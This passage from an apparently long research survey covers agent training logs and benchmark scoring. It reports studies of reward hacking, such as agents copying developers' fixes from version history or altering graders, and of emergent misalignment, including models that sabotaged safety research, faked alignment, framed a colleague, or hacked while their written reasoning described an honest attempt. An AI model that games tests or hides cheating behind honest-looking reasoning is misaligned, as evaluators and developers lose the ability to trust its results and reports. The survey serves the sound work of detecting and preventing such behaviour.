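One objection to masking is that an agent never penalized for running out of time may learn to waste it. In both masked rows of the table, training discourages wrong submissions but not running out of steps. A larger share of unsuccessful attempts should therefore end by running out of steps rather than by submitting a wrong fix.

There is some evidence for the objection, but not much. The long answers in *VL Norm* fit it, but they come from a small model on a puzzle. In DeepSWE's training with masking, the number of steps per run rose while the amount of text per step fell. Together AI considers this a benefit, because the agent spreads its reasoning over more steps. Some of the extra steps could also be wasted, and the published curves don't include a run without masking for comparison.

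*SWE-Master* also found longer runs, although it used half credit instead of masking. The agent tended to submit earlier before reinforcement learning, but afterwards its most common run length was 120 to 140 turns, close to the limit of 150. Its success rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, so some of the extra work was useful, but raising the limit beyond 125 turns added little.

A developer can penalise wasteful behaviour directly instead of penalising length. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, penalises idling, looping and hitting the cap only in unsuccessful runs, so an agent is not penalised for taking a long time to succeed. But it penalises repeated searches even when the answer is right. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises the third consecutive use of the same command, and commands that only wait or do nothing. Like the scan for repeated actions in the opening section,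 such rules could wrongly flag an agent that has good reason to wait.

Pardo and colleagues' distinction suggests that running out of time is a real failure if users will impose the same limit. In that case, the agent should see the time remaining and receive some penalty for exceeding the limit. Masking makes more sense if the limit exists only to save computing power during training, particularly if few runs reach it.

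### Infrastructure failures in benchmark scores

Benchmark designers face the same choice when scoring a run that broke off. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates infrastructure failures from agent failures. Its benchmark tests whether agents gather enough evidence before taking actions such as issuing a refund. Wrong decisions, invalid tool calls and running out of budget through the agent's own behaviour all count as agent failures. If a network or server fault stops a run, the system retries a limited number of times, but it never automatically repeats an action such as a refund. A run that still can't finish is left unscored.

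Some benchmarks report coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. Suppose that 60 of 100 planned runs succeed, 30 fail and 10 crash. The success rate is 67% if the benchmark leaves out the crashes and 60% if it counts them as failures. From the 67% rate and the 90% coverage, readers can work out that the success rate would have been between 60% and 70% if no run had crashed.

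Lin and colleagues scored every run in their main test, but 194 of 1,980 runs in one follow-up test went unscored. Both setups that used the Qwen model lost so many runs that the researchers published no accuracy for them. They also do not count an unscored run as a decision not to act. Some of their tasks reward agents for holding back, so a crash before an agent issued a refund, for example, would otherwise look like good judgement.

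It is sometimes hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs. With three times the resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed runs were going to fail anyway. Leaving those crashes out would therefore have inflated the agent's score. If it had solved half of all the tasks, for example, its score would have risen from 50% to 53%.

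With no resource limits, infrastructure errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits. Most of that gain came after resources had been tripled, when agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of statistics packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Such a crash depends on both the agent's choice of method and the machine's memory.

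Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. It advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the agents ran under the same documented conditions. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked.

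In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents, so the ranking was more reliable than the individual scores. Many runs marked "failed" were probably better than their labels suggest.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resource limits generous enough not to affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

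### A leaderboard that stored ungraded runs as failures

Coverage helps only if the benchmark identifies the runs it didn't score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found a case where this didn't happen on HAL, a leaderboard that publishes full records of its agents' runs. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, the leaderboard's shared testing software eliminates common implementation bugs.

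In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's tests, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran the same models with two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the conversation. Tool-Calling was designed for this benchmark, and the Generalist for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist seemed much worse, scoring 13 points lower across the nine models that used both.

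TAU-bench grades a conversation only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited, but the simulated customer often didn't reply with the signal, so the grader never ran and the system stored a score of zero. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded conversations ended after a median of nine actions, far below any limit, and were not cut off.

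Liu repeated the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's software and applied its own grading rule, without running any model again. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. The results for five of the models show how uneven the change was:

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
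| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The tie is an average across nine models. The Generalist still trailed with seven of them, by 1 to 11 points, and led by about 10 points with the other two. Each result rests on only 40 to 82 Generalist conversations, so the small gaps could easily be due to chance.

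The rise to 0.43 also overstates how many tasks the Generalist had actively solved. Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct solution only reads the database. TAU-bench passes any conversation on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did very little. This rule is weak, but Tool-Calling had already benefited from it, so applying it to both scaffolds is fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 ungraded conversations that were stored as failures although the agent had clearly succeeded, making the required change itself.

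### The grader's actions in the agent's record

To grade a conversation, TAU-bench resets the database and carries out the reference solution, then compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. The grader and the agent act through the same software, which records all their actions in one list. HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 archived records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record shows the complete reference solution.

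In an invented example of such a record, a customer wants a different flight, and the agent looks up the reservation but then gives up.

| Order | Recorded action | Who performed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the reservation | Agent |
| 2 | Transfers the customer to a human | Agent |
| 3 | Looks up the reservation | Grader |
| 4 | Changes the flight | Grader |
| 5 | Sends a closing message | Agent |

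HAL's records don't include the last column. In Generalist conversations that ended with a transfer, the grader's actions are in the middle of the record, so deleting the end doesn't remove them. Liu's first count missed 73 conversations for this reason.

Liu warns that a model trained on these records would partly learn to copy the grader. The likely harm depends on the training method. A model cloned from the record above would learn to change a flight after handing the customer to someone else. Keeping only successful runs doesn't help, because the grader repeats the agent's correct change, and the clone could learn to make every change twice. A method that penalises failed runs would discourage step 4, which is the correct action. Relabelling a run with a goal it achieved could credit the agent with a flight change it never made. The reference solutions are also the answers to the benchmark,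 so a model trained on them would have an unfair advantage on it. Liu did not train a model to measure any of these effects.

The records are still usable because HAL's raw logs contain what each model wrote. Liu matched the recorded actions against these logs to remove the grader's actions. On tasks with at least two reference actions, repeating the recorded actions reproduced the stored score 70% of the time before this cleaning and 92% afterwards.

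### The maintainers' response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced them and added warnings to the leaderboard, including one about a third error, in which HAL had counted some model calls twice and so doubled the reported cost of many runs. On the airline page, the maintainers now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound and tell users to remove the reference actions before using the records. But as of 3 November the archived records were unchanged, and anyone who had downloaded them earlier would not see the warning.

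Liu proposes several checks:

- **Graded fraction:** publish the share of runs that reached the grader next to each score. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have exposed the Generalist's problem immediately.
- **Provenance:** mark each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's, and run the reference solution in a separate environment or save it to a separate list.
- **Cost:** count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the total with nested calls and the total without them. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting.
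- **Grader version:** name the version behind each score, and list every result that changes when a new version regrades old runs.
- **Errata:** put a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, so that it travels with every copy.

The graded fraction would not show every error. Liu also regraded old runs from τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. For four files, the new software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the tools the simulated user needed. It graded every run, but the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual calls but did not stop. Liu therefore recommends that regrading fail outright if too many tool replies differ from the recorded ones.

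Terminal-Bench's new version numbers deal with part of this problem. A change in the first number means developers must rerun their agents, and a change in the second means they only need to regrade the saved runs. If only the third number changes, the old scores remain valid.

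## Records that succeeded by cheating

The airline leaderboard in the previous section stored some successful runs as failures. Storing a failed run as a success is harder to notice, because the run passes every test. An agent can get a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. A filter that keeps only runs scored as successes will keep these runs too, along with the run in the opening section that skipped the refund check.

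While collecting runs for SWE-Lego, Tao and colleagues found that their teacher model sometimes cheated by finding the developers' own fix in a project's version history. For real bugs, they removed every change made after the date of the bug report. For artificial bugs, which a program had inserted into working code, they deleted the whole history because the earlier versions contained the correct code.

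Closing the loophole lowered the share of usable runs on 100 tasks from 31% to 30%, a drop of one run, and lengthened the average run from 61.8 to 62.5 turns. More than 1% of runs may have cheated, because an agent that can't look up a fix may still work it out. But the small drop suggests that developers lose little data by closing the loophole. Tao and colleagues also tested their trained agents without the history, and they warn that the same loophole may have inflated other teams' scores.

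### How often a pass hides a poor process

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many passing runs in public logs are cheats. The closest measurement is of a milder flaw. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent repeated failed edits, undid its own progress, skipped checking or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

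Their program labels each action in a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then compares the run with a map built from other passing runs on the same task and scores it from 0 to 100. A passing run that scores below 47 counts as lucky. The 10.7% figure depends on that cutoff, which they chose on a separate set of runs because it best separated passes from failures.

Cheating is different from passing by luck, and the score might not detect it at all. An agent that reads the fix in the version history, copies it and runs the tests has explored, edited and checked in a sensible order. If several agents did this on the same task, their runs would also become part of the map of good solutions.

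*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases of agents cheating on benchmarks. Agents found benchmark answers online, returned stored answers instead of computing them, and altered the code that graded their work. The cases come from many benchmarks, but the collection does not show how often agents cheat. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read the logs as well as the scores.

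Someone looking for cheats in a log needs knowledge that the log lacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, and argues that the training record alone can't expose the hacks. An answer the checker accepts could be correct or could exploit a gap in the checker, and the verdict and the resulting model parameters would be the same in both cases. Even a complete record can't distinguish them if its only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. A person who knows that copying the developers' fix is against the rules can supply the missing information, as can a second set of tests.

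### Cheating learned from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether finding and removing every cheat is enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with one wrong test case among its tests. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one, and they counted any such exception as a hack.

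The experiment had three steps:

1. They generated answers with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 answers.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers, either with the original system prompt or without it.

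The model hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind when training kept the prompt. Leaving the prompt out made it hack significantly more, even though every answer it had learned from was honest. The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on hacks with the prompt in place. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison with hack-only training is uneven, because a model trained with the prompt can learn to cheat when asked and not otherwise.

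Azarbal and colleagues think the model learns the tendency from the reasoning before each answer. In the kept answers, 50% of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. A model trained on these passages without the prompt learns to think about passing the tests even when not asked to.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from patterns in another model's output that seem unrelated to that trait. This seems to work best between copies of the same model, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Training without the prompt raised GPT-4o's hack rate and lowered the initially high rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't easily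 explain the whole effect.

A more direct test would remove the reasoning and train only on the code. Azarbal and colleagues agree that this test would be valuable but had not run it. They saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that it explains why today's leading models cheat. The effect still matters to anyone cleaning logs, because trainers often strip instructions from transcripts. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, removed the hints that had helped their model succeed. If the removed text encouraged cheating, filtering by outcome may not remove its influence.

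### What else a model learns from cheating

The cheats in these datasets are often harmless in themselves, such as code that passes one test and fails all other inputs. The larger worry is emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on simple conversations in which the assistant games its grading. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models went on to cheat on new, more realistic tasks, and that only some of them became misaligned in other ways. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and also found broad misalignment. A control set of similar conversations without the gaming produced none, so the misalignment came from the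 cheating rather than the style of the data.

Models can also learn how to cheat without becoming inclined to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that were trained on examples of exploits and tested on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

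In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case. They told models about possible hacks, through prompts or training documents, and trained them by reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

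Outside teams have reproduced the hacking more easily than the misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Averaged over six tests, misalignment reached 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs where a prompt described the hacks, and 12.8% in one run where documents had described them. More than four-fifths of the 12.8% came from one scenario, in which a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague. The model framed the colleague 65% of the time. The same model drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run with the hacks disabled, which makes the increase less certain.

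Golechha and colleagues also found that when training penalised the models for moving too far from their original behaviour, some hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. Someone who filters a log by reading the agent's reasoning could miss these hacks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and repeated each condition five times. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, and it was lower after training on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

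Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of coding tasks without telling the models that hacks existed. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated in new settings, but they showed no new misalignment on Anthropic's tests. This held even when the prompt condemned cheating as evil and the models cheated anyway. The researchers suggest that varied tasks teach a set of separate tricks instead of a general character, or that documents about reward hacking lead a model to associate it with malice. They also say their training may have been too weak.

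Both of their models did become misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code. Writing insecure code is a different fault from cheating, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason not to assume that imitating bad records is as safe as their reinforcement learning was.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Filters miss some cheats, so a cleaned log usually contains a few among many good runs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a similar mixture, with insecure code in place of cheats. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The figure was 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code. Some misalignment appeared under such prompts even when insecure code was only 5% of the data.

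Adding good data afterwards helped more. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, compared with 0% for the original model.

These experiments used small datasets and did not involve reward hacking. But they suggest that a developer who has trained a model on an imperfectly filtered log should test it both on tasks that resemble those in the log and on general questions.

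### How inoculation prompting works

A developer who can't find all the cheats can instead change the instructions that go with them. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, and the prompt used after training does not. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, and *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reward hacking. The team added an instruction before each coding problem, such as one to write code that works only on the given test, and left the recorded answers unchanged.

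Tan and colleagues propose that adding an instruction to cheat to the training prompt works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. If a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.01 when the prompt simply asks for a solution, the cloning loss on that answer is 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. In a simple model with one choice, training pushes the model towards the recorded answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model has much less to learn about cheating, and part of what it does learn may apply only when the instruction is present. Training still pushes at full strength on skills that the instruction doesn't mention, such as correct Python syntax.

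Tan and colleagues showed how selective this can be by training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it replied in Spanish without capitals.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. On insecure code, a prompt that mentioned hidden errors greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not. In another test, after the researchers taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction, which supports their explanation. The same method worked less well with "Alice", who wrote in capitals.

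### Results on records of cheating

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on recorded solutions that were all hacks. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly and hacked less than it had before training. It had apparently learned how to write code and follow instructions from useless solutions. All four prompts did better than ordinary training followed by telling the model, at use, to write a general solution. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use doesn't by itself explain the result.

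The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It did not significantly reduce performance on the trained tasks when the data contained none of the unwanted behaviour. This matters because most runs in real logs may be honest, and nobody knows which ones aren't. On one dataset, however, the model became worse at following other instructions.

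Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour. Across four settings, this score correlated with how well the prompt later worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The method failed for Qwen-2-7B, which didn't follow any of the candidates before training. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

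A general prompt used during training may prevent broad misalignment without removing the specific behaviour the model was trained on. Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets, including the one from *School of Reward Hacks*. Broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour from the training data, even without the prompt. A developer who also wants an agent to stop cheating therefore needs a training prompt that is specifically about cheating.

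Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable limits its misalignment. Jose and Stastny told their model this during training. It still learned to hack nearly every time, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit, and a prompt that asked for hacks gave the highest average misalignment. They consider their result inconclusive because misalignment rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

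### When inoculation fails

The model may still behave badly when someone asks it to, or happens to use similar words. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Without a system prompt, the model seemed aligned on other topics. With the training prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had learned from another model's responses, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own.

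Harmless prompts can have the same effect. GPT-4.1 models inoculated on insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful or honest, although the original model did not when given the same prompts. In the trivia test, training GPT-4.1 on its own responses removed this problem, but this did not work for every model. Logs from a stronger teacher, which coding agents usually learn from, are therefore riskier than a model's own.

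Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. Inoculation may also wear off with longer training, and it requires the developer to know in advance what kind of cheating the log contains.

Jose and Stastny tried to avoid changing the training prompts. They first trained their model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but this was a poor guide to what it would learn from hacking. After it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

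### Labels, instructions and where the prompt changes

Inoculation resembles an older method from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), in which Korbak and colleagues added quality markers to a model's training text. This is the conditioning described in the opening section, later used for robot movements in π∗0.6. Wichers and colleagues point out that such methods need a label for each record, whereas inoculation needs only a description of the fault.

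The difference matters most when cheats go undetected. If the labels come from the tests, a successful cheat is labelled "good", and prompting the model for "good" behaviour later also prompts it to cheat. Inoculation adds the same instruction to the start of every run, so it doesn't depend on finding the cheats. But when the labels are accurate, conditioning teaches the model more directly which behaviour to produce.

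The experiment with honest answers fits the same pattern, with the prompts reversed. Azarbal and other researchers later developed it into a remedy called recontextualisation.

| Method | Prompt when the answers were produced | Prompt during training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, prompt removed | Encourages cheating | Neutral | Rises, if it was rare before |
| Inoculation | Any | Asks for cheating | Falls |
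| Recontextualisation | Discourages cheating | More tolerant of it | Can fall |

In each case, the model seems to learn the difference between what the training prompt asks for and what the record contains, so a log is incomplete without the instructions the agent received.

### Seeing a cheat and training on one

When agents work as a team, one agent's cheat can end up in another's transcript, where it might serve as an example. A model doesn't always follow it. When Wichers and colleagues put a cheating solution in Mixtral's prompt, the model did not start to cheat.

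Reading a record affects an agent through its transcript but doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new agent without that transcript has learned nothing from the record. Training does change the parameters, and the behaviour can then appear in every later copy of the model, even when the transcript contains no example.

A developer might later train on the log of a team in which several agents copied one teammate's cheat. The log would mark all of those runs as successes, and cheating could be the most common behaviour in it even if few agents would have thought of it alone. Leaving the teammate's messages out of the loss wouldn't help, because each agent's own cheat would still be a training target. Deleting those messages could make things worse, since the model would then learn to cheat without being shown an example. Keeping them in the transcript might work like an inoculation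 prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that a cheating example in Mixtral's prompt had this effect when used in training, but they did not test logs from teams of agents.
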